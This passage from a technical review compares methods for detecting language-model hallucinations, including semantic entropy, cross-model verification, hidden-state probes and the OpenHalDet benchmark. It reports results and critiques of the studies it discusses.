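| Test set | All answers wrong | Most answers wrong | Fault in the detector | Generator declined to answer |
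|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, *Jeopardy!* | 21.4% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B, Kaggle | 5.2% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Human-labelled, *Jeopardy!* | 8.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Human-labelled, Kaggle | 11.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

HalluCounter made 117 errors on Llama-3-70B's answers to 500 *Jeopardy!* questions, and 107 of those errors were of the "Goldfinger" kind. On the human-labelled sets, this kind makes up 51% of the errors for *Jeopardy!* and 58% for Kaggle.

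Llama-3-70B probably hardly varied its answers to each *Jeopardy!* question. HalluCounter gave all ten answers to each question the same flag, as it would if the answers were identical. This may not hold for the original model, because the researchers list a version that the company Groq fine-tuned to use software tools.

### How often errors repeat

The share of errors that repeat varies widely between datasets. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a looser criterion, which requires only that all the sampled answers fall into one meaning cluster. The share of hallucinated questions that met this criterion ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions,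 to 99% on summaries of financial documents.

These shares limit the AUC that semantic entropy can reach. Suppose that a share *a* of the hallucinated questions have all their answers in one cluster. Their entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, so at best they tie with correct answers, and a tie counts as half. Even if the score ranked every other hallucination perfectly,

AUC ≤ 1 − a/2.

The limit is about 0.94 if 12% of the errors repeat, 0.80 if 39% do, and 0.50 if 99% do. On a test set where every hallucination repeats, semantic entropy can't do better than chance, and it does worse than chance if the generator varies some of its correct answers.

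The same problem occurs in code. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that go through a list backwards in different ways. All three leave the last element out of the count, so they behave identically and end up in the same cluster.

One proposed remedy, from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning*, is to train the generator on several differently worded answers to each question, so that its answers vary more when it is unsure. This is only an option for someone who can retrain the model. The training also has to bring out different claims to raise semantic entropy, because different wordings of the same wrong answer would still form one cluster.

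### An oracle trained on agreement alone

Most errors don't repeat perfectly, so a better measure of agreement might still catch more of them. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) tested how much better such a measure could get. For each question, they sampled the answer to be judged at a temperature of 0.1, then ten more answers at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 labelled the first answer as right or wrong. An NLI model then rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each of the ten samples entails each of the others, which gives a 10 × 10 matrix.

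The untrained scores in the study are all formulas applied to this matrix. Semantic entropy rounds the entries to yes or no, forms clusters and computes their entropy. Mean pairwise distance is simpler:

distance = 1 − (average of all the entries).

For the ten answers to the fax clue, an ideal NLI model would return 1 for 49 pairs of "Modem" answers, 4 pairs of "Fax machine" answers and the one pairing of "Telegraph" with itself. The average over all 100 pairs is 0.54, so the distance is 0.46. Ten copies of "Goldfinger" would have a distance of 0. Three other scores treat the matrix as a network of answers and measure how closely connected the answers are.

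Xue and colleagues replaced these fixed formulas with a trained classifier, a two-layer graph convolutional network that they call an oracle. The ten answers are points in a graph, and the entailment ratings set the strength of the links between them. Each layer mixes every point's values with those of the points it is linked to, and training adjusts the network's weights to predict GPT-4's labels. The researchers tested the oracle on samples they hadn't used to train it. Its AUC estimates the best result any method could get from the matrix.

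Xue and colleagues compared the oracle with the untrained scores on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B as generators. In all six combinations, the best untrained score had an AUC close to the oracle's, though the paper only charts the AUCs and doesn't state the size of the remaining gaps. They conclude that existing scores already use nearly all the information in the matrix, so a better formula would add little.

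This supports untrained scores less than it first appears to. The best score differed between combinations, though mean pairwise distance and two of the network scores were consistently strong. Choosing among them requires labelled answers, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds particularly when there is enough validation data. The oracle also gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. A larger network or more training data might find patterns that this one missed, in which case both the oracle and the scores would fall short of the true ceiling.

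### Checking uncertain cases with a second model

Since the ceiling applies to one model's agreement with itself, Xue and colleagues added a second model, the verifier. It answers the same question ten times, and the NLI model rates the agreement between each of the generator's samples and each of the verifier's. If the verifier always gave the right answer, the average rating would be the probability that a sample from the generator is correct, and a weaker verifier gives a rougher estimate of that probability.

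One of their examples asks who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. An ideal NLI model would find agreement in 82 of the 100 pairs of these answers, which gives a distance of 0.18. The measured distance was 0.183. Mixtral, although the weaker model, named Chris Rea all ten times, and the distance between the two models' answers was 0.922.

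A second oracle, trained on both matrices, had a clearly higher AUC than the one trained on self-agreement. A weighted average of the two distances, with a suitable weight, came close to this new ceiling. But checking every question is expensive if the verifier is large, so the researchers designed a procedure that checks only some of them:

1. Sample ten answers from the generator and compute their mean pairwise distance.
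2. If the distance is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
3. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
4. Otherwise, sample ten answers from the verifier and compute the distance between the two models' answers. Flag the answer unless this distance is below a third threshold.

The user sets the share *p* of questions that should fall between the first two thresholds. If the generator has N₁ parameters and the verifier N₂, the extra computation relative to the self-agreement check is roughly

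p · N₂ / N₁.

Checking every question with a 70-billion-parameter verifier takes ten times as much compute as the self-agreement check with a 7-billion-parameter generator.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairings of five models on SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They used 400 answers to choose the thresholds and 400 to test them. The table gives the results with Llama-3-70B as verifier, averaged over the other four models as generators.

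| Question set | Largest gain in AUC | Share checked for 70% of the gain | Share checked for 90% | Share checked for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

A gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is large compared with the average of 0.03 that Chauhan and colleagues got from combining scores on short answers, though the baselines and generators differ. The method saves less computation than the paper's phrase "very low computational cost" suggests, because keeping 95% of the gain still requires the verifier for 72% to 86.5% of the questions. For the generator with 7 billion parameters, this takes about seven to nine times as much computation as the self-agreement check. Skipping the verifier on more than half of the questions would still keep 70% of the gain.

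A smaller verifier uses less compute and can still help detect a strong generator's wrong answers. When Llama-2-13B checked Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose at first as more questions went to the verifier, then fell. A weak verifier's answer often differs from the generator's because the verifier is wrong, so it is most useful on questions where the generator is already uncertain.

The procedure can accept a wrong answer unchecked if the model repeats it consistently. "Goldfinger" has a distance of 0, so the procedure accepts it without consulting the verifier whenever the lower threshold is above 0. The Elkie Brooks answer reaches the verifier only if the lower threshold is no higher than 0.183. Some of the errors that a second model could catch are among the answers that the generator gives consistently, which may partly explain why the last quarter of the gain takes so many extra checks.

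Choosing the thresholds requires labels, but thresholds chosen on different questions from the same dataset worked almost as well. The researchers also prove a bound on how far the test AUC can fall below the validation AUC, but it is too loose to be informative at this scale. With 200 hallucinated and 200 correct answers and 20 candidates for each of two thresholds, the bound allows a drop of 0.35, several times the gain from the verifier.

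Before this study, Zhang, Li and colleagues argued in *SAC3* (2023) that self-consistency misses two kinds of hallucination, one tied to the wording of the question and one tied to the model, and proposed cross-checks to catch both. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a later paper, supports using a second model to catch repeated errors in particular. It reports that models disagree with each other more on wrong answers specifically when the generator's own answers are consistent. Its method needs only the text from a small group of models similar in size to the generator. Cross-model methods cannot catch an error that all the models share.

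### False claims that follow other false claims

A long answer can contain a different kind of consistent error, in which one false claim leads to the next. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects the later claims as well as it detects the first. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of unsupported claims that began a run with that of unsupported claims that directly followed another.

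| Generator | Mean entropy, first false claim | Mean entropy, later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti suggests that a model treats its own false claim as settled once it has written it. If an answer gives a scientist the wrong birthplace, for example, a false statement about her schooling there may follow with little uncertainty. This explanation fits his measurements of the models' uncertainty about the next token, which jumped at the start of a false claim and fell by half within one token.

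Semantic entropy is lower on the later claims but not zero, and the published comparison includes no supported claims, so the test doesn't establish that the score goes "blind" there, as Chakrabarti describes it. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, the score could still rank the false ones above them. An AUC within each part of the answer would show whether it does. The very small p-values (below 10⁻¹⁶) overstate the certainty if the test treated claims from the same answer as independent. The drop in all four models is better evidence that the effect is real. Chakrabarti says a direct comparison of detectors on these claims remains to be done.

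He also makes a theoretical argument, in which he compares the probabilities that the generator gives to each possible token with those from a stronger model and measures how much the gap varies from token to token. Nobody can calculate this quantity from the generator's probabilities alone, so he argues that detectors based on them can't detect it. But a score based on those probabilities can still predict the quantity, and in his own data the generator's uncertainty rises with it at the start of a false claim.

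### What agreement leaves out

Xue and colleagues' ceiling applies only to detectors whose sole input is the entailment matrix. The matrix doesn't include the text of the question or answers, or the token probabilities. It covers only the ten other samples, not the answer being judged. If that answer is "Fax machine" and most of the samples are "Modem", HalluCounter and SelfCheckGPT can use the mismatch as a clue, but the oracle can't.

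Other ways of comparing the samples may also add information. Chauhan and colleagues combined consistency scores that included exact matches and word similarity, which an entailment rating doesn't fully capture. Their classifiers could therefore improve on the best single score without contradicting the ceiling. But when an answer never changes, exact matches and word similarity have no differences to detect either.

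Token probabilities can differ between answers even when all the samples agree. If a generator gives an answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all repeat it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At a probability of 0.99, they will do so 90% of the time. Both answers can therefore have a semantic entropy of 0 despite their different probabilities. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) makes the general point that token confidence can in principle catch a consistent error if the model gave its words a low probability.

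*From Tokens to Semantics* tested whether token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when all the samples fall into one cluster. On six of seven datasets, the median of a score based on these probabilities was higher for questions with hallucinated answers than for the others. This difference shows that token probabilities carry some information about these errors, but not how many a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the model repeats a wrong answer and gives its tokens high probability, neither consistency scores nor token probabilities will flag it.

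A classifier that reads the text can also get around the ceiling by learning which questions and answers tend to go wrong. In HalluCounter, reading the text helped BERT most on Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers, but these are also the answers with the most undetected repeated errors. Urlana and colleagues don't name the classifier behind their error counts, but their other whole-system results use the best classifier for each generator, which in this case reads the text. If they also used it for the error counts, reading the text wasn't enough to catch the errors on the 107 missed questions.

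Common misconceptions are hard for all of these methods to detect, since a model that learned one in training may state it confidently every time, and other models may have learned it too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, using five samples per question. Mean entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUC was 0.58. Hidden-state probes reached AUCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

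## Hidden-state probes against semantic entropy

A hidden-state probe can flag a wrong answer that the generator repeats every time, because it reads the generator's activations and doesn't rely on disagreement between sampled answers. Studies conflict on whether it detects more hallucinations overall than semantic entropy. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.87 for a linear probe on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for semantic entropy than for the probe on short answers by smaller models, with 0.83 against 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 against 0.72 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The two studies differ in answer length, training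 labels and how they applied semantic entropy, and any of these could change the ranking.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a logistic regression on one vector of activations. If h is the vector that a chosen layer computes at a chosen token, the probe's estimate that the answer is hallucinated is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h has about 4,000 numbers, so training sets about 4,000 weights and the constant b.

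A linear probe with more weights than labelled training answers can usually fit those answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularisation counters this by adding a penalty to the training loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A weight then grows large only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty.

Researchers choose the probe's layer in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues use the last layer, Obeso and colleagues use the one 95% of the way through the model, and Phillips and colleagues pick the one that does best in cross-validation on the training answers.

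The choice of token determines what the probe can detect. A probe applied to the last token of the question can only estimate how likely the generator is to get that question wrong, so it would give "Modem" and "Fax machine" the same score on the fax question, as semantic entropy does. A probe applied to the tokens of the answer can score the two answers differently.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

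Kossen and colleagues train a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they store the activations from one answer and compute the discrete semantic entropy of ten other answers. They then split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and fit a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations.

The split minimizes the sum of squared differences between each entropy and its group's mean. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.80, 1.6 and 1.8, and the fax question's is 0.80. The sum is 0.45 with the fax question in the low group and 0.56 with it in the high group, so its label is "low". If the last two entropies were 1.2 and 1.3, its label would be "high". The same question can therefore get different labels in different training sets.

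These probes predict the high and low labels with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers. The AUCs are only slightly lower when the probes use the last token of the question. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

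A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses, such as "Goldfinger", which the model repeats across samples, but a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct could learn to flag them.

### Early results

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on true and false statements. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simpler probe on language models' own answers, as a supervised baseline for semantic entropy. Across 30 combinations of five question sets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 and the probe 0.687. The probe did no better than an untrained entropy score based on token probabilities (0.691), and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

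Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors are a main category of mistake, because semantic entropy outperformed a probe even though a probe can also detect consistent errors. But their probe may have been too weak to support that conclusion. It had several thousand weights but only 400 training examples per question set, and it used the last layer, which is often not the best one. Kossen and colleagues found that, for sentence-length answers, probes often worked best in the middle layers, and they suggest that the last layers mostly carry information about the next token.

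Kossen and colleagues compared probes trained on correctness with probes trained on semantic entropy. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the two kinds of probe had average AUCs within 0.03 of each other for every model. On new question sets, the semantic entropy probes' AUCs were 0.02 to 0.11 higher. One possible reason is that a correctness probe learns which topics the generator gets wrong in the training set, and this doesn't carry over to other questions. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still did better than both probes on the new sets.

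### Names and dates in long answers

Obeso and colleagues judge individual entities in an answer, such as names, dates and citations. They prompted language models to write detailed answers of up to 2,048 tokens on subjects including medicine and court cases. A Claude model then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude marked it "not supported" or "insufficient information".

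Labelling a long answer cost about $0.70. The probes for the two main generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, were trained on about 25,000 answers from five models. About 22,000 of those answers were long, so labelling them would have cost roughly $15,000.

The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. An error may affect only some of those tokens, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training gradually shifts from fitting the label on every token to fitting it on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

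The study also tests a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which trains small adapters inside the generator's layers together with the probe. The adapters change the activations, so they can also change what the generator writes. With the settings used for the main results, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the adapted 8B model's answers to the original's 34% of the time. A stronger penalty on changes to the output raised this to 53% and lowered the AUC on LongFact, one of the sets of long answers, only from 0.894 to 0.890.

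| AUC | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Perplexity | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
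| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, 8B | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Token entropy measures how evenly the generator spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Neither HealthBench (medical questions with long answers) nor MATH (mathematics problems) was in the training data.

On long answers, the linear probe beats every untrained score by at least 0.09. The probe catches 65% of hallucinated entities in the 70B model's LongFact answers, while semantic entropy catches 39%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities. But for the 8B model, the linear probe and semantic entropy perform almost equally on TriviaQA and MATH, and token entropy beats both on TriviaQA.

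The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, Claude caught 81% but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

This noise may favour the probes. The labelling instructions tell Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" when it can't confirm them. A probe could learn that obscure details usually get this label, whether or not they are true, and semantic entropy can't. The probes scored slightly higher when a different Claude model labelled the test answers, so they haven't just learned the quirks of one labeller. But this check wouldn't reveal a bias that both Claude models share.

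Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA probes to stop the generator whenever a token scored above 0.5. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, this cut the share of questions Llama-3.3-70B attempted from 76% to 19% and raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 28% to 50%. Out of 100 questions, the model would go from about 21 right and 55 wrong answers to about 10 right and 9 wrong, losing more than half of its correct answers along with most of its errors.

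### Short answers to trivia and medical questions

Phillips and colleagues used four generators with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each generator and question set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. A language model judged one low-temperature answer per question, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten further samples.

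The probe is a regularised logistic regression on the last token of the question. The table gives the AUC of semantic entropy, then the probe, then a classifier that combines the two.

| Generator | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
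| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |
| Average | 0.826 / 0.801 / 0.839 | 0.760 / 0.721 / 0.744 | 0.702 / 0.659 / 0.691 |

Semantic entropy beats the probe in eight of the twelve combinations, loses in three and ties in one. It has the highest average of any single method on all three question sets. The individual results are uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.06. MedicalQA is especially noisy because the generators answered only 26 to 35 of its 150 test questions correctly.

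A probe trained to predict semantic entropy did worse than semantic entropy itself, with average AUCs of 0.745, 0.723 and 0.610 on the three datasets. It roughly matched the correctness probe on BioASQ, but its AUC was about 0.05 lower on the other two.

To score a new question, both probes need only one pass over it, before the generator answers, and no further samples.

### Why the ranking reverses

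Semantic entropy works well for short answers because all ten samples respond to the same question, so differences in meaning usually reflect uncertainty about the fact. To score an entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before it and sample ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length. These continuations may state different kinds of facts. After "She was born in", a generator might write "1948" four times, "Ohio" three times and "a small town" three times. The entropy is 1.09, higher than for the fax question, although all three could be true of the same person.

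Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that resampling parts of a long text produces this kind of variation. They instead split the text into claims, have a language model write six questions that each individual claim would answer, and sample three answers to each question. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions, counting the original claim as one of the answers to each. On 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, this method beat two baselines that ask the model whether a claim is true. Obeso and colleagues didn't test this method, so their AUC of 0.71 for semantic entropy may understate how well it can work on long answers.

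Scores that use no samples also do worse on long answers, so the sampling method can't fully explain the drop. For the 8B model, the AUC of token entropy falls from 0.938 on TriviaQA to 0.742 on LongFact. Asking the generators whether their own sentences contained hallucinations gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Part of the drop may come from the TriviaQA test, which includes only questions the generator got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. This removes many of the hard cases.

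The probe's performance depends heavily on the type of data it is trained on. When Obeso and colleagues trained the 8B model's linear probe only on short answers, its AUC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than when they trained it on long ones. That would put it close to perplexity, which needs no labels. Most of the probe's lead on long answers therefore seems to depend on training on labelled long answers.

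The number of labels probably matters too, but the evidence for this is less clear. Phillips and colleagues trained each probe on 700 labels, one per answer. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 answers, and each long one contained many labelled entities. But their linear probes for three other generators were trained on only 2,000 long answers each and had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.85 on LongFact. Retraining Phillips and colleagues' probes on several thousand answers would show whether the original probes had too little data.

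Phillips and colleagues' probe also runs before the generator has written an answer, so it has less information about that answer. Kossen and colleagues found that this lowers performance only slightly when predicting semantic entropy, which describes the question as a whole. The drop could be larger when predicting correctness, because the same generator can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

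The generator may also affect the ranking. On TriviaQA, the linear probe's lead over semantic entropy grows from 0.01 for the 8B model to 0.14 for the 70B model, mainly because semantic entropy does worse. The larger model may repeat more of its errors, as Llama-3-70B did on *Jeopardy!*. However, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked about equally well from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

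The probe needs less computation than semantic entropy in both settings, and the difference is much larger for long answers. For an answer containing 40 entities, Obeso and colleagues' version of semantic entropy samples 400 continuations. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of continuations for each entity in both directions, for a total of 3,600 comparisons. The linear probe adds one weighted sum per token and can flag an entity while the model is still generating the answer.

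### Combining a probe with semantic entropy

Phillips and colleagues combine the two methods in a logistic regression on the semantic entropy and the probe's output. The combination beats the probe alone in all twelve cases, by an average of 0.03 AUC. It beats semantic entropy alone in only five, and its average AUC is 0.005 lower than that of semantic entropy. The paper describes consistent improvements over the entropy scores, but even when results are averaged over the four generators, the combination improves on semantic entropy only on TriviaQA.

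The probe helps most with Qwen3-4B. Many of this model's TriviaQA answers have a semantic entropy of 0, and some of them are wrong. Among these answers, the probe often gives the wrong ones higher scores than the correct ones. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raises the AUC from 0.844 to 0.910, which is direct evidence that a probe can catch some of the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

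The losses probably occur because the researchers trained the probe and the combining classifier on the same 700 answers. A probe with thousands of weights fits its own training answers better than new ones, so the combining classifier was trained on scores that overstated the probe's reliability. For Ministral-8B on MedicalQA, semantic entropy alone has an AUC of 0.772, well above the combination's 0.628 and the probe's 0.569. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but call it mild. A common remedy is to train the combining classifier on probe scores for answers left out of the probe's training.

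Adding the correctness probe to scores that take less compute works more reliably. It improves the AUC of the average negative log-probability in ten of twelve cases and the AUC of the semantic entropy probe in nine. On TriviaQA, the two kinds of probe together have an average AUC of 0.824, almost equal to semantic entropy's 0.826, and they need no extra sampled answers at test time. On BioASQ and MedicalQA, their combined AUC is still 0.03 to 0.04 below that of semantic entropy.

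The study focuses mainly on systems that decline to answer when the risk is too high. The researchers set a target, such as at most 10% wrong among the questions answered, and choose the threshold on the 150 validation questions. They then measure how far the error rate on the test questions is from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduces this gap in only five of twelve cases. For Ministral-8B on BioASQ, the paper's example, adding the probe reduces the gap from 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy and from 0.187 to 0.070 for the average negative log-probability. The probe therefore mainly makes up for the weakness of the log-probability score, which takes less compute than semantic entropy.

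### When a simple probe is enough

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, test whether probes need to be more elaborate than logistic regression. In what they call a paired-example test, a model processes correct and hallucinated answers from a dataset instead of writing its own, and they record its activations at the last token. The test covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, one of questions and two of dialogues.

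A regularised logistic regression on the best layer had an average AUC of 0.952. A neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of the regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and none of twelve more elaborate designs did better. Azaria and Mitchell's type of network scored 0.919 in the same test. Logistic regression scored only 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.918 on the last, so the choice of layer mattered more than the complexity of the classifier. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, stronger regularisation also raised the AUC on the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957.

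Lee and colleagues explain these results by a shift in the average activation. If μ₁ is the mean vector for hallucinated answers and μ₀ the mean for correct ones, the shift is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Scoring each answer by how far its activations lie along δ gives an AUC of 0.834. The rest of the gain to 0.952 comes largely from correcting for noise that activations share. Suppose activation A averages 1 higher for hallucinated answers, while activation B has the same average for both classes. If most of the random variation in A also appears in B, subtracting B from A removes that shared variation. If the values are normally distributed, with a shared variance of 1 and a separate variance of 0.1 in A, the AUC is 0.75 for A alone and 0.99 for A − B.

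A logistic regression can learn such subtractions, but with thousands of activations it can also fit chance patterns as if they were shared noise. Regularisation limits this. Linear discriminant analysis estimates the shared noise explicitly, and Lee and colleagues reached 0.920 with a version that stabilises the estimates. They conclude that elaborate probes are mostly handling this estimation problem rather than finding a more complicated signal.

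Removing the shift δ from the activations lowered the AUC to 0.499, which the paper presents as confirmation that the shift is necessary. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because once both classes have the same mean in the training data, a logistic regression fits best with every weight at zero. It would therefore score about 0.5 on any dataset, even if a non-linear classifier could still separate the classes. The near tie between logistic regression and the neural network is better evidence that the signal is simple, because the network could have used non-linear patterns.

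The larger limitation is that the models didn't write the supplied answers. Lee and colleagues tested whether this matters on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated itself, 370 of them hallucinated. The δ computed from the supplied answers had an AUC of 0.477 on the generated ones, no better than chance, and was almost at right angles to the δ computed from the generated answers. The direction that separates a dataset's correct and wrong answers may therefore partly reflect how people or other models wrote them.

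This check used only the direction δ, so it doesn't show how well the full logistic regression would transfer, or whether a simple probe trained on generated answers would be enough. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that a more complex probe can help on generated answers. On the 8B model's own LongFact answers, the LoRA probe's AUC was 0.04 higher than the linear probe's, although this gain came from changing the activations as well as classifying them differently.

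## Benchmarks that run many detectors on the same answers

Studies of hidden-state probes and semantic entropy reach different rankings partly because each one generates and labels its own answers. A shared benchmark removes this difference by giving every detector the same answers and labels. The broadest one, *OpenHalDet* (June 2026), runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Detectors trained on labelled answers have the highest AUC in seven of its eight scenarios, but no single detector leads in all of them. Two smaller benchmarks, *HalluScan* and an audit of compressed models, rank detectors using very few answers.

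### Scenarios, labels and detectors

The eight scenarios in *OpenHalDet* are question answering (eight datasets), answers based on retrieved documents, summaries, school mathematics, university-level theorem problems, Python code, calls to software tools, and reading comprehension in many languages. The main generators are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model generated one main answer per question and five more samples at temperature 1.

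GPT-4o-mini labelled every main answer by comparing it with the reference answers and any known wrong answers. The benchmark leaves out replies in which the generator declined to answer. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the code, whereas Chauhan and colleagues ran each program against test cases. A working program that differs from the reference solution could therefore be labelled as hallucinated here.

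Each dataset is split separately, with 60% of the answers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. For Llama-3.2-3B, the published test-set sizes range from 33 answers (for the code dataset HumanEval) to 1,966, so the training sets have roughly 100 to 5,900 answers. The test answers are new to the trained detectors but come from the same dataset and generator as the training answers.

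Ten of the detectors need no hallucination labels, if the two versions of SelfCheckGPT count separately. Most are familiar from other studies, including semantic entropy, perplexity, word overlap between samples and self-evaluation, which is the P(True) method. The other seven read the generator's activations and use labels. Five of them learn directly to predict the label:

- SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe, here a neural network on the last layer.
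- MIND, a neural network on the last token's activations and the average over the answer.
- PRISM, a neural network on activations recorded with an added prompt.
- ICR Probe, a neural network on measures of how each layer changes the activations.
- SEP, a logistic regression on activations at two token positions.

SEP stands for semantic entropy probe, but this version predicts hallucination labels instead of semantic entropy, so its results don't test the method of Kossen and colleagues. The original MIND creates its own training labels, but this version uses the benchmark's. The remaining two detectors, HaloScope and CCS, use labels only to choose settings or to decide whether a high or low score means "hallucinated".

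### Which detectors lead in each scenario

*OpenHalDet* groups detectors by the access they need: text only, token probabilities or activations. The table shows the published AUCs averaged over the four main generators. The last two columns regroup the detectors by whether they are trained and show the best of each kind.

| Scenario | Text only | Token probabilities | Activations | Best trained detector | Best untrained detector |
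|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.656 | 0.670 | 0.675 | SAPLMA, 0.780 | Self-evaluation, 0.727 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.627 | SAPLMA, 0.745 | Perplexity, 0.689 |
| Summaries | 0.578 | 0.559 | 0.583 | PRISM, 0.655 | SelfCheckGPT-NLI, 0.631 |
| School mathematics | 0.676 | 0.708 | 0.707 | MIND, 0.790 | Self-evaluation, 0.787 |
| Theorem problems | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.674 | MIND, 0.801 | Length-normalised entropy, 0.707 |
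| Code | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.619 | SAPLMA, 0.666 | Self-evaluation, 0.680 |
| Tool calls | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.718 | SAPLMA, 0.892 | Perplexity, 0.769 |
| Many languages | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.640 | MIND, 0.738 | Perplexity, 0.705 |

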